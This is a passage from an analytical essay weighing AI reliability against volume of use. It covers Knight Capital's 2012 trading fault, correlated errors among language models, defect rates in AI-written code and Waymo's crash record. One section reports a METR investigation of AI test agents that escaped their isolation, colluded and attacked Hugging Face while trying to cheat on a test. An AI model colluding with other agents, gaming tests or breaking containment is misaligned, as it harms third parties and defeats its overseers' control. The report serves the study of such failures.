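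Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. The router still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That function used a counter to determine when it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and didn't test whether the old function still worked.

In July 2012 Knight replaced the old function with new code that was turned on by the same switch. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked. Before the market opened on 1 August, the router's internal systems sent staff 97 emails about an error. The emails weren't designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

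When trading began at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the new orders switched on the old function, which kept buying and selling because its counter no longer worked. Knight's engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the other seven, which made them fail in the same way.

In 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of others it hadn't meant to sell. Getting out of these positions cost it more than $460 million, about $10 million for each minute of the fault. Other investors got unusually good or bad prices, because Knight's trades made up more than half the volume in 37 stocks whose prices moved by over 10 per cent.

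If each trade counts as an action, one forgotten copy caused millions of failures. A clerk who misread an instruction could also have repeated the mistake, but probably only a few times before a colleague noticed. Greater speed raises N within a single incident, so quick detection becomes more valuable.

The two events also call for different precautions. A second technician might have prevented Knight's loss with a few minutes of checking, because there was a specific error to find. A reviewer trying to prevent the crash of 6 May 2010 would have had to work out how thousands of traders' programs would react to one another on a bad day for the market.

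### Do the safeguards work?

Regulators and exchanges use safeguards against such events. *Pre-trade checks* block an order that looks wrong or would take a firm over its limits. A *kill switch* cuts a firm's program off from the market. *Price bands* prevent trades at prices too far from recent ones, and *trading halts* pause the market so that people can reconsider.

Knight's case shows how easily a firm can believe its pre-trade checks are adequate when they aren't. The SEC adopted a rule requiring such checks in November 2010, and most of it took effect in July 2011, more than a year before the disaster. Knight reviewed its controls and concluded that it complied, but the reviewers mostly confirmed that existing controls worked and never considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

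The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could stop trading. At the average rate that morning, an automatic limit would have stopped the router within about a second. Instead, staff had to notice the problem on a monitoring screen that didn't show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight already had automatic stops for some of its other trading.

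Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but didn't check whether others could also send bad orders. Small failures help only if people draw a general enough lesson from them. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the rule (SEC, 2013).

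A kill switch might have saved Knight most of its money, but only if someone had been willing to use it. Staff spent 45 minutes looking for the cause while the router kept trading. They had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

The best evidence for halts is the five-second pause in 2010, after which the E-mini stopped falling. Kirilenko and colleagues favour more short pauses followed by an orderly reopening, because these give slower buyers time to arrive. But the price might have stopped falling soon anyway, and a single case can't rule that out. The pause also covered only one market, and shares continued to fall elsewhere. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), written when Chilton was a CFTC commissioner, describes how traders carried the disruption from one venue to others within minutes.

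Trading halts can also make a disruption worse. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that stopped share trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 per cent fall. The market hit both limits on the first day and again three days later, and the authorities then suspended the rule. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before a halt could trap them. In the United States, price limits triggered more than 1,200 halts on 24 August 2015, which made it harder to value some funds. How well a halt works therefore seems to depend on its length, its threshold and whether related markets stop at the same time.

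### Did algorithms make markets more fragile?

Market makers have to pay for staff and equipment all day, and they cover that cost by earning a little on each trade. Kirilenko and colleagues argue that if faster traders leave market makers with losing trades whenever prices move, the market makers will hold fewer contracts and be less able to absorb a sudden sale. The economists couldn't measure this effect because the CFTC cut off academic access to the data after their first results appeared.

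Defenders of algorithmic trading can point to cheaper trading and to how quickly the 2010 crash ended. Markets also crashed before high-frequency trading. The Dow Jones index of American shares fell by 22.6 per cent on 19 October 1987 and took more than a year to recover. However, some large investors were already selling by computerised rules that day. Even Kirilenko and colleagues think flash crashes probably do little to impair a market's basic functions.

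The dispute is hard to settle by counting crashes. If a market had one severe flash crash in ten years, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from one every two years to one every 400. Ordinary days are common, so the savings on them are much easier to measure. Algorithmic trading has probably made most trades cheaper, but nobody has shown whether it has made rare crashes more or less damaging overall.

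In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms relying on similar AI models might take similar positions and sell at once in a crisis. It also said a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make that stress more likely. These were warnings about possible behaviour, not findings from trading records.

*The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026), which proposes a team of AI agents to manage investments, acknowledges a similar risk. Its 21 agents use different methods to build portfolios, but if they share one language model, their variety could amount to "a single hidden bet". The risk is smaller where the agents rely on ordinary mathematical programs, because those programs' answers differ for reasons unrelated to the model. The paper suggests using models from several companies, which would help only if those models make different mistakes.

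### Language models that make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so they would have matched a third of the time by chance. In another comparison, of 349 models, pairs that were both wrong agreed 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent by chance.

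Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One explanation is that better models no longer make the easy, idiosyncratic mistakes, so the mistakes they still make are on questions that all models get wrong. If so, the reliability gains that lower p may also make the remaining failures more correlated.

Shared mistakes can still become less common overall. Suppose two models each get 20 per cent of questions wrong and give the same wrong answer to 5 per cent. After both improve, they each get 5 per cent wrong and give the same wrong answer to 2.4 per cent. When one model makes a mistake, the other is now almost twice as likely to make the same one, but shared mistakes have fallen by about half.

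Later studies using newer models also find shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, the best single model on 90.5 per cent, and at least one of the 15 models on 98.4 per cent. The vote may have scored lower partly because it included weak models.

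Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 developers on 330 mathematics problems. Every model failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2 per cent. A statistical model based on how often pairs of models fail together predicted that all of them would fail on only 2.3 per cent. So someone who has measured the correlation between pairs could still underestimate the chance that everything fails at once. The finding rests on very few problems, though, and an error in the answer key would also make every model appear wrong.

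*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. These figures probably overstate how many flaws the models share, because when something unlikely happens, all sensible forecasters are wrong in the same direction, even if they work independently.

People make correlated mistakes too. Engineers have long tried to make software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and combining the versions' outputs by vote. In a classic experiment, Knight and Leveson found that the teams' programs often failed on the same inputs. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested this approach with 12 language models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the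 share of correct solutions from 88 to 91 per cent, which was 44 per cent of the gain possible if failures were independent. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30 per cent of the possible gain. Mixing models therefore helps, but much less than it would if their failures were independent.

The same problem weakens checks by a second AI. Suppose an agent gets 1 per cent of its actions wrong. If a reviewer catches 90 per cent of those mistakes, 0.1 per cent of all actions are uncaught mistakes. If the reviewer shares the agent's blind spot on half of the mistakes and catches 90 per cent of the rest, the figure rises to 0.55 per cent. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrate weaker models because they mark a wrong answer as correct if they would have given it themselves.

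Shared errors can also concentrate harm on particular people. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a language model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent would have received no interviews. When each firm chose a model at random, about 20 per cent received none. Some of those applicants may have been a poor fit for the job, so the figure doesn't measure how many were wrongly rejected. But if one firm's model underrates an applicant, the other firms' models may do the same.

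Buyers can't judge their exposure just by counting suppliers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends testing how models behave, because models from different companies may fail alike. Several suppliers may have built their products on the same open-weight model. A supplier can also cause failures unrelated to a model's answers. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. An AI company that hosts one model for thousands of firms could cause a similar failure with one bad update.

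### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, the AI agents' failures had a common cause, and the agents also interacted. OpenAI was running a hacking test with agents that it meant to keep apart. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research institute that evaluates AI systems, about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. METR found that the attack grew out of a joint effort to cheat on the test.

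Many of the agents had the same problem, because OpenAI had unintentionally given them tasks that nobody could complete. Together they achieved things none could have alone, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. The investigators had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse much of the huge record, so some details may be wrong.

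A developer can estimate how often each agent fails by testing them one at a time, but will learn little about what hundreds of them might do together. Isolating agents is a sensible precaution because it stops most pairs from interacting. In this case it failed because the agents all installed software through the same service and used that service to post messages to each other.

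## AI-written code: more output against fewer defects per line

Software offers the most direct test of premise 3 on AI itself, because programmers took up AI early, they keep a dated record of every change, and automatic tools can scan the code for mistakes.

### Four ways to count defects

A *defect* is a mistake in a program, and a *vulnerability* is a defect that an attacker could use, for example to read other people's messages. When people argue about whether AI has made code safer, they may mean the number of defects per 1,000 lines (the *defect density*), the number of new defects each month, the stock of defects that nobody has fixed yet, or the number that attackers actually exploit. A simple equation links density, new defects and the stock:

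change in stock = lines added × defect density − defects fixed

Suppose a team adds 100,000 lines of code a month with one defect per 1,000 lines, and fixes 80 defects a month. It adds 100 defects a month, so the number of unfixed defects grows by 20. The team then adopts AI, adds 250,000 lines a month with 0.6 defects per 1,000 lines, and fixes 140 defects. Defects per line have fallen by 40 per cent, but the team now adds 150 defects a month, 50 per cent more than before. The number of unfixed defects still grows, but only by 10 a month.

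Any harm comes later, when an attacker exploits a defect or the program breaks by itself. Most defects never cause harm, so the number of defects per line is only a rough guide to the failure rate p.

### How much more code people produce

Technology companies often report what share of their code AI writes. The head of Claude Code said in late 2025 that the tool had written all of his contributions to it, according to *VibeGuard* (2026). Outsiders can't check that claim, and Anthropic sells the tool. The share also doesn't show how much total output has grown. If AI writes 90 per cent of a firm's code, the total may be unchanged, with AI doing nine tenths of the work people used to do, or it may have grown tenfold, with people writing as much as before.

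Records from inside a company are more useful. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double output, measured in *pull requests*, which are sets of code changes submitted for review before merging. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total rose 3.1-fold because the number of active developers grew too. AI's share of pull requests rose from almost nothing to about 90 per cent.

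The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so with the same number of defects per line it would contain about 74 per cent more defects. AI caused only part of the growth in output. After allowing for changes that affected everyone at the company, He and colleagues estimate that AI raised pull requests per developer about 1.5-fold. The company paid for unlimited use of the tools, so other firms may gain less.

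When a change causes trouble, programmers can *revert* it, which restores the old code. The share of pull requests that were reverts (the revert rate) stayed flat or fell slightly, and He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But if the revert rate stays flat while the volume doubles, the number of reverts doubles too. In this company, the statistical model linked AI use by April 2026 to 1.8 times as many pull requests per developer and 1.4 times as many reverts, even though the revert rate was about a fifth lower.

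Reverts also leave out failures that nobody caught, including unnoticed vulnerabilities, and reviewers at the company were commenting on a much smaller share of pull requests than before.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The researchers matched each developer who adopted AI with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. Developers who had adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside them and agents that work alone produced 17.3 times as many lines of code, 2.8 times as many *commits* (saved sets of changes) and 2.5 times as many pull requests. But they published only 1.3 times as many *releases*, the packaged versions that other people install. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still have to do, such as reviewing code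 and launching products.

Releases may measure exposure better than lines do, because a flaw in a program puts people at risk only if someone runs it. But counting releases can miss some growth. These figures imply about 13 times as many new lines per release as before. If even a tenth of the extra lines were released, each release would contain more than twice as much new code as before. Companies that run websites can also update them without publishing a release.

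### Vulnerabilities per line

In 2021 researchers tested GitHub Copilot, then an autocomplete tool, on tasks where security mistakes are common. About 40 per cent of its programs were vulnerable, according to *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026). That version of Copilot is long obsolete, and the test didn't show how often people would have made the same mistakes. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) notes that security benchmarks for AI code typically still lack a matched human baseline.

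Wessling, of the security-testing company Veracode, has since reported that 45 per cent of AI-written samples failed security tests and that newer and larger models did no better, according to *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026). *VibeGuard* cites a finding by CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, that AI code has 1.7 times as many problems overall. Both companies benefit when customers worry about AI code, so their figures are worth following up but are weak evidence on their own.

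Two academic studies from 2026 compared AI and human code in real projects and got different results. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, searched GitHub for code with comments crediting an AI tool. They matched each piece with code of similar length from the same project, written before the project's first known use of AI. Then they ran CodeQL, a program that scans code for suspicious patterns.

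CodeQL raised 10.04 alerts per 1,000 lines of AI code, 26 per cent fewer than the 13.56 per 1,000 lines of human code. High-risk alerts were about equally common, at 0.514 per 1,000 lines for AI code and 0.520 for human code. AI code had more high-risk alerts in C and JavaScript and fewer in Java and Python.

This sample runs to the end of 2025 and consists mostly of code from general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. Programmers who credit an AI tool in a comment may check its work more carefully than others do. The most common alerts were for unused or ineffective code, which seldom helps an attacker. People made more follow-up changes to the AI-assisted code over the next 90 days, perhaps because they found more to repair.

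*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers used coding agents, mainly Claude Code. The logs recorded whether a person or the agent had written each line. The researchers ran a different scanner, Semgrep, on the code before and after each commit to count the vulnerabilities each commit introduced and removed.

| Who wrote the committed code | Introduced per 1,000 added lines | Fixed per 1,000 added lines | Net increase |
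|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| People and agents | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Agents, more than 99% | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.39 |

*Vibe coding*, in which the agent writes practically everything, introduced nearly four times as many vulnerabilities per line as human coding. When people and agents shared the writing, they introduced slightly more vulnerabilities than people alone but fixed twice as many, so the net increase was about the same.

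The human rate may be misleadingly low. Across all the commits, the rate of new vulnerabilities was 0.13, barely above the rate for people alone. People's own commits must therefore have contained most of the added lines, and vibe coding only a few per cent, even though it accounted for 41 per cent of the sessions. If some of the human commits were bulk imports of existing files, they would have diluted the human rate. Vibe coders may also have been building different kinds of software, such as web apps, where the scanner flags more vulnerabilities.

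Flaws in AI-written code seem about as serious as those in human-written code. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) found a median severity score of 7.00 for vulnerabilities introduced by AI and 7.10 for those introduced by people. Attackers could reach 86.8 per cent of the AI vulnerabilities over a network, compared with 80.8 per cent of the human ones.

These comparisons show what may happen when AI takes over human work, but not whether AI itself has become more reliable, as premise 3 assumes. Testing that would require comparing older and newer models on the same work. The only such result here is Wessling's claim that newer models did no better, and it comes from a vendor.

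### How far density would have to fall

If output doubles, defect density has to halve to keep the number of new defects per month constant. The table shows how far density would have to fall to offset the output growth measured in the two productivity studies. In the rows for commits, pull requests and releases, "density" means defects per commit, pull request or release.

| Measure of output | Growth | Fall in density needed |
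|---|---|---|
| Lines per developer (Demirer and colleagues) | 17.3-fold | 94% |
| Pull requests, whole company (He and colleagues) | 3.1-fold | 68% |
| Commits per developer (Demirer and colleagues) | 2.8-fold | 64% |
| Lines per developer (He and colleagues) | 2.4-fold | 58% |
| Releases per developer (Demirer and colleagues) | 1.3-fold | 23% |

The most favourable comparison, the 26 per cent difference that Mao and colleagues found, would offset the extra output only in the last row. Total alerts would fall by about 4 per cent with 1.3 times as many releases, each containing as much new code as before, but rise by about 77 per cent with 2.4 times as many lines. High-risk alerts would rise in both cases because their density hardly differed between AI and human code.

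Combining figures from different studies is risky because AI may write longer code to do the same job. Suppose a person writes a function in 50 lines and makes one mistake, and an AI writes it in 100 lines and also makes one. The AI's version has twice as many lines and half the defect density, but the same number of defects. The calculation works only if the growth in lines and the defect density are measured on the same code. The 17.3-fold rise in lines probably includes a lot of padding, so a 94 per cent fall in density is probably more than developers would need to keep total defects from rising.

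Baumann and colleagues avoid part of this problem by measuring new and fixed vulnerabilities in the same commits. At their rates, a team that adds 100,000 lines a month without agents would introduce 12 vulnerabilities and fix four, a net increase of eight. If the team began sharing the work with agents and added 240,000 lines a month, it would introduce 36 and fix 19, a net increase of 17. If agents wrote practically everything, the team would introduce 113 and fix 19, a net increase of 94.

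The team that shares the work would have to fix 28 vulnerabilities a month instead of 19 to bring the monthly increase back to eight, while the vibe-coding team would have to fix 105. The first target seems achievable, particularly if AI does some of the searching.

### AI that finds and fixes flaws

AI can shrink the stock of defects by searching old code that nobody had time to check. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests that fixed bugs rose 2.6-fold per developer in the same model, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. The researchers couldn't tell whether these fixes repaired old defects or new ones in AI code. The stock may have fallen if the defects were old, but if AI had introduced them a month earlier, the extra fixes were only part of the work created by using it.

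There is a little evidence against the second explanation. In the week after merging an AI-written change, developers submitted more fixes than after merging other changes, but the number of new features they submitted rose by almost the same amount. They seem to have been doing more work in general rather than repairing AI code. But the test counted any fix by the same person in the same project, so it couldn't show which change had made a fix necessary.

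Most changes by agents leave the number of vulnerabilities unchanged. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examined agents' pull requests that had attracted no discussion and found that 98.53 per cent made no net difference to that number. But even changes meant to improve security can add flaws. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) scanned 675 such pull requests and found, for instance, that 11.1 per cent of the accepted ones from the coding tool Cursor introduced at least one weakness.

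A fix protects people only once they have installed it. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) points out that a good patch has to remove the vulnerability without breaking anything else, and that users need to hear about it quickly. Attackers can study a published patch to learn where the flaw was, so someone who delays installing it may be in more danger than before its release. Attackers can also use AI to search for flaws. Faster discovery reduces harm only if defenders write and distribute patches before attackers can exploit the flaws.

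### Code that nobody runs

In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, developers committed only 59 per cent of the code that agents wrote, so much of it never reached a user. The vulnerability rates above already count only committed code, so this is no reason to reduce them.

Committed code can also have very few users. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) describes an Anthropic project in which Claude added nearly 500,000 lines within a few weeks. At the vibe-coding rate, that much code would contain about 235 new vulnerabilities. The project is a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run, and its flaws endanger hardly anyone unless people start to rely on it.

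App stores show a similar gap between supply and use. Demirer and colleagues found that more new apps had appeared across four large marketplaces since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased. The harm from these apps therefore depends less on their number than on whether the ones people choose are less secure than the ones they would otherwise have chosen. The marketplaces don't cover software that companies write for their own use, and a flaw in a bank's internal system could do more harm than thousands of apps that few people use.

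Some vibe-coded software is already online, though. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities in 200 such applications, an average of about six each. To judge whether six is a lot, we would need a similar set of applications written by people, and we would need to know how many users each application has and what kind of data it holds.

### Counts of published vulnerabilities

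Researchers at Georgia Tech trace software vulnerabilities listed in CVE, a public catalogue, back to the code change that introduced them and look for the signature of an AI tool. Their *Bad Vibes*, published in April 2026, reports 74 confirmed cases. The team found about 18 of these over seven months of 2025 and 56 in the first three months of 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports six in January, 15 in February and 35 in March.

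That is a rise from under three a month to nearly 19. But AI was writing a rapidly growing amount of code, so the count could rise even if each line was safer than the human line it replaced. The count also depends on which tools leave a signature. Claude Code and Copilot account for most of the cases, partly because they leave the clearest signatures, so the count would grow if programmers switched to them from other tools.

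Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, told The Register that the true number was likely to be five to ten times what the team could detect (*Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*). He gave the example of OpenClaw, an apparently vibe-coded project with more than 300 security advisories, of which the team could confidently link only about 20 to AI.

AI's share of reported vulnerabilities looks small. *Vibe Security Radar*, a public tracker run by Georgia Tech SSLab, listed 78 AI-linked vulnerabilities among 46,831 advisories in late March 2026, which is less than 0.2 per cent. Only 24 per cent of the advisories came with a fix, which the researchers presumably need to trace a flaw to its origin. Among those advisories, the AI-linked share is about 0.7 per cent, and it would be 7 per cent if there were ten times as many cases.

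By comparison, about 29 per cent of GitHub repositories used coding agents by February 2026, according to a study cited in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026). The comparison doesn't show that AI code is safer than average, because people often discover vulnerabilities years after the code was written, and most AI code is too new for anyone to have found its flaws.

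A rise in the total number of published vulnerabilities would also be hard to interpret, because it partly reflects more searching. Suppose programmers add 600 vulnerabilities a year and searchers find 500 and get them fixed, so the number of unfixed vulnerabilities grows by 100 a year. With AI, programmers add 900 a year, but searchers find 1,500 and get them fixed. The number published each year triples, while the number unfixed falls by 600 a year.

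### Whether total harm has risen

AI has probably increased the number of new defects. Output per developer grew substantially in both large studies, and no comparison of AI and human code shows a drop in defect density big enough to offset the growth in lines or pull requests. The evidence that AI has increased the stock of unfixed defects is weaker. That stock was growing in the open-source projects that Baumann and colleagues studied, but it grew even where people wrote all the code, and nobody has a comparable figure for the software that most people depend on.

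None of these studies shows that total harm has risen. Researchers have counted scanner alerts, reverts and published vulnerabilities, but not the attacks and breakdowns that AI code caused or that AI prevented. A better test would be to sample successful attacks each year, trace each exploited flaw to the change that introduced it, and record whether a person or an AI wrote that change. For the next few years, many of those flaws would probably still be in code that people wrote before AI tools were common.

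Software isn't yet a clear case of more reliable AI causing more total harm either, because coding tools have become cheaper and more capable, but nobody has shown that their code has far fewer defects per line than before. A 90 per cent fall in defects per line would outweigh every increase in output in the table except the 17-fold rise in lines.

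## Harm avoided when AI replaces human work

When AI writes code that a programmer would otherwise have written, the mistakes the programmer would have made don't occur. Premise 4 is that the harm AI avoids in this way does not cancel the harm it adds.

### The break-even ratio

Suppose an insurance company's staff would have handled 10,000 claims this year, and their mistakes would have caused an average of $10 of harm per claim, or $100,000 in total. If an AI system takes over all the claims and causes $2 of harm per claim, the total falls to $20,000. Because the system is cheap, the company also uses it for work that nobody did before. Total harm returns to $100,000 once the system handles 50,000 claims a year.

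In general, total harm falls as long as

total AI volume ÷ replaced volume < human harm per action ÷ AI harm per action

The right-hand side is the *break-even ratio*. An AI that causes one fifth of the human harm per action has a ratio of 5, so it can take up to five actions for each human action it replaces before total harm exceeds its old level. At least a fifth of its work must therefore replace human work to keep total harm from rising.

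Replaced volume is the amount of work people would have done without AI, which may differ from what they did the year before. If the insurer would otherwise have hired more staff and handled 12,000 claims, the replaced volume is 12,000 claims.

The ratio for code is low. The most favourable comparison in the previous section, 26 per cent fewer scanner alerts per line, gives a ratio of only 1.35, and output has probably grown by a larger factor. Self-driving cars have a much higher ratio, and researchers have measured it far better.

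### Waymo's record

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. According to its safety data, they had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. They had about 183 crashes in which somebody was hurt, while about 1,024 would be expected over the same distance at the human crash rate.

Waymo's reduction in injury crashes varies by crash type. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96 per cent below the human benchmark, and those involving pedestrians were 93 per cent below. Rear-end injury crashes were only 48 per cent below, and they make up nearly half of the injury crashes that remain. In most of them, another vehicle probably hit the Waymo. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, studied reports from all the American operators and found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, another vehicle hit the driverless car about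 eight times as often as the reverse.

Waymo's own researchers built the human benchmark. They started with police records and mileage estimates for the counties where the cars operate, leaving out freeways. They gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most, because crashes are more common in dense areas. They also raised the human injury figure to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues used the same method in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles.

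The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, did a separate analysis. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covered 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. Until June 2025 companies had to report even tiny scrapes by driverless cars, so the researchers read each crash description and kept only the 64 Waymo crashes that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They compared these with police-reported crashes by human drivers. Waymo's crash rate was 68 per cent lower (95 per cent confidence interval 60 to 75 per cent), and its injury crash rate was 81 per cent lower (interval 68 to 89 per cent). The study is a preprint and still relies on Waymo for its mileage and most of the crash descriptions.

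| Comparison | Human crashes per million miles | Waymo crashes per million miles | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo: serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 19 |
| Waymo: any injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 5.6 |
| IIHS: any injury | 1.49 | 0.28 | 5.3 |
| IIHS: all police-reportable crashes | 4.06 | 1.28 | 3.2 |
| IIHS: the same, San Francisco only | 2.40 | 1.56 | 1.5 |

The ratio of 19 is based on three serious crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers. Given random variation, three crashes is consistent with a true average anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8, so the ratio might be as low as 6.6.

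The two analyses agree closely on injuries overall but not in San Francisco, where Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. Unreported crashes explain only a small part of that gap. Most of it is presumably because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including quieter places where Waymo drives less. Their comparison therefore probably understates Waymo's relative safety in San Francisco, but it also shows how much the break-even ratio depends on which human drivers are used for comparison.

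### Extra travel

Waymo's 271 million miles so far are less than 0.01% of what Americans drive in a year, so nobody can yet observe how much more people would travel if driverless cars were common. In *Projecting Travelers into a World of Self-Driving Cars* (2018), Harb, Xiao and colleagues simulated this by giving 13 people in the San Francisco Bay Area up to 60 hours of free chauffeur service in one week. They tracked the participants' travel in that week and the weeks before and after. Like a self-driving car, a chauffeur could take the children to football practice or collect the shopping without the owner in the car.

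Vehicle mileage rose by 83 per cent, according to Jalopnik's *Zombie Miles And Napa Weekends*, whereas Harb had expected a rise of about 20 or 30 per cent. People made more evening trips and travelled further, and the cars covered many miles with only the chauffeur inside.

A larger experiment found a smaller increase. *Simulating Life with Personally-Owned Autonomous Vehicles through a Naturalistic Experiment* (Harb, 2022) reports that total vehicle mileage rose by 60 per cent across 43 households around Sacramento. More than half of the increase came from trips without a passenger. Use of public transport fell by 70 per cent and cycling by 38 per cent. *Real-World Simulations of Life with an Autonomous Vehicle Suggest Increased Mobility* (Harb, Walker and colleagues, 2021) reports that some households took the chauffeured car to San Francisco, about 90 miles away, instead of the train or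 bus.

These increases may be too high as forecasts, because the service was free and people with a chauffeur for only one week have a reason to fit in as many errands as they can. But a week is too short for anyone to move further from work, as they might if they had a self-driving car.

Robotaxis charge for each trip, which gives passengers less reason to take extra trips, but the cars still drive empty between passengers. In 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues kept in their analysis, the Waymo car was empty. If empty and occupied cars crash equally often per mile, Waymo's cars drove about two miles for every mile with a passenger. Replacing people's own cars at that rate would about double the miles driven. Replacing Ubers would add less, because Uber drivers also drive around without passengers. Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, written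 with researchers at Hunter College, argues that robotaxis would still add to traffic in New York, partly because they would struggle to find parking and keep driving instead.

Waymo replies that it would have to raise total mileage by more than 80 per cent to cause a net increase in crashes, which it considers unrealistic. That figure is right only if the extra miles are as dangerous as human driving and the increase is measured against the miles Waymo replaces rather than all driving. If Waymo's own cars drive the extra miles, with 18 per cent as many injury crashes per mile as human drivers, Waymo could add about 4.6 miles for every mile it replaced before injury crashes increased overall. If it replaced 1 per cent of a city's driving, the extra miles would therefore cancel the benefit once they reached about 4.6 per cent of the city's total.

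### A worked estimate

The table combines the crash rates with the two chauffeur experiments. It assumes that driverless cars replace 100 million miles of human driving, that mileage then rises by 60 or 83 per cent, and that driverless cars crash at the same rate on the extra miles. In the second row, the human drivers they replace have half as many injury crashes as the average driver.

| Crashes counted | People drive 100 million miles | AI drives 160 million | AI drives 183 million |
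|---|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes | 149 | 45 | 51 |
| Injury crashes, safer drivers replaced | 75 | 45 | 51 |
| All police-reportable crashes | 406 | 205 | 234 |
| The same, at San Francisco's rates | 240 | 250 | 285 |

Injury crashes fall by about two thirds in the first row and by at least 30 per cent in the second. Only the San Francisco rates, which are the least favourable to Waymo, produce an increase. So premise 4 probably fails for self-driving cars as safe as Waymo's, even if people respond by travelling much more. It would hold for cars only slightly safer than human drivers, because with 60 per cent more travel, a driverless car has to be 37.5 per cent safer per mile to keep total harm constant.

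The estimate applies crash rates from robotaxis to privately owned cars. Private owners might neglect maintenance, or drive in snow and on country roads, where Waymo has little experience. The estimate also ignores trips that replace train journeys. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar*, objects that human drivers are too easy a standard because public transport is far safer than any car. A robotaxi trip that replaces a train journey therefore adds nearly all of its risk to the total.

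### What the comparison can miss

The people AI replaces may be safer than average. Robotaxis replace many professional drivers, who are usually sober and know the city, so comparing robotaxis with a group that includes drunk teenagers overstates the harm they avoid. Open Plans made this objection and claimed that Waymo's rate of fatal and serious crashes was 1.5 times that of New York's taxis, Ubers and Lyfts. The researchers later retracted their safety analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data, according to an editor's note on *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (Nessen, 2026). Before the retraction, City Journal's *Are Autonomous Cars More Dangerous Than Uber Drivers?* had pointed out that the claim was based on three Waymo crashes and that the confidence intervals for the two fleets overlapped.

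The objection still makes sense without those figures. If the replaced drivers have half as many injury crashes as average, the break-even ratio falls from 5.6 to 2.8. Some evidence suggests that a tougher standard wouldn't change the result much. A study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo, which Waymo describes as under peer review, covered 25 million miles and compared Waymo with people driving recent cars, who make fewer claims than other drivers. Waymo had 90 per cent fewer injury claims than this group and 92 per cent fewer than all drivers. However, people who drive recent cars are not necessarily professional drivers.

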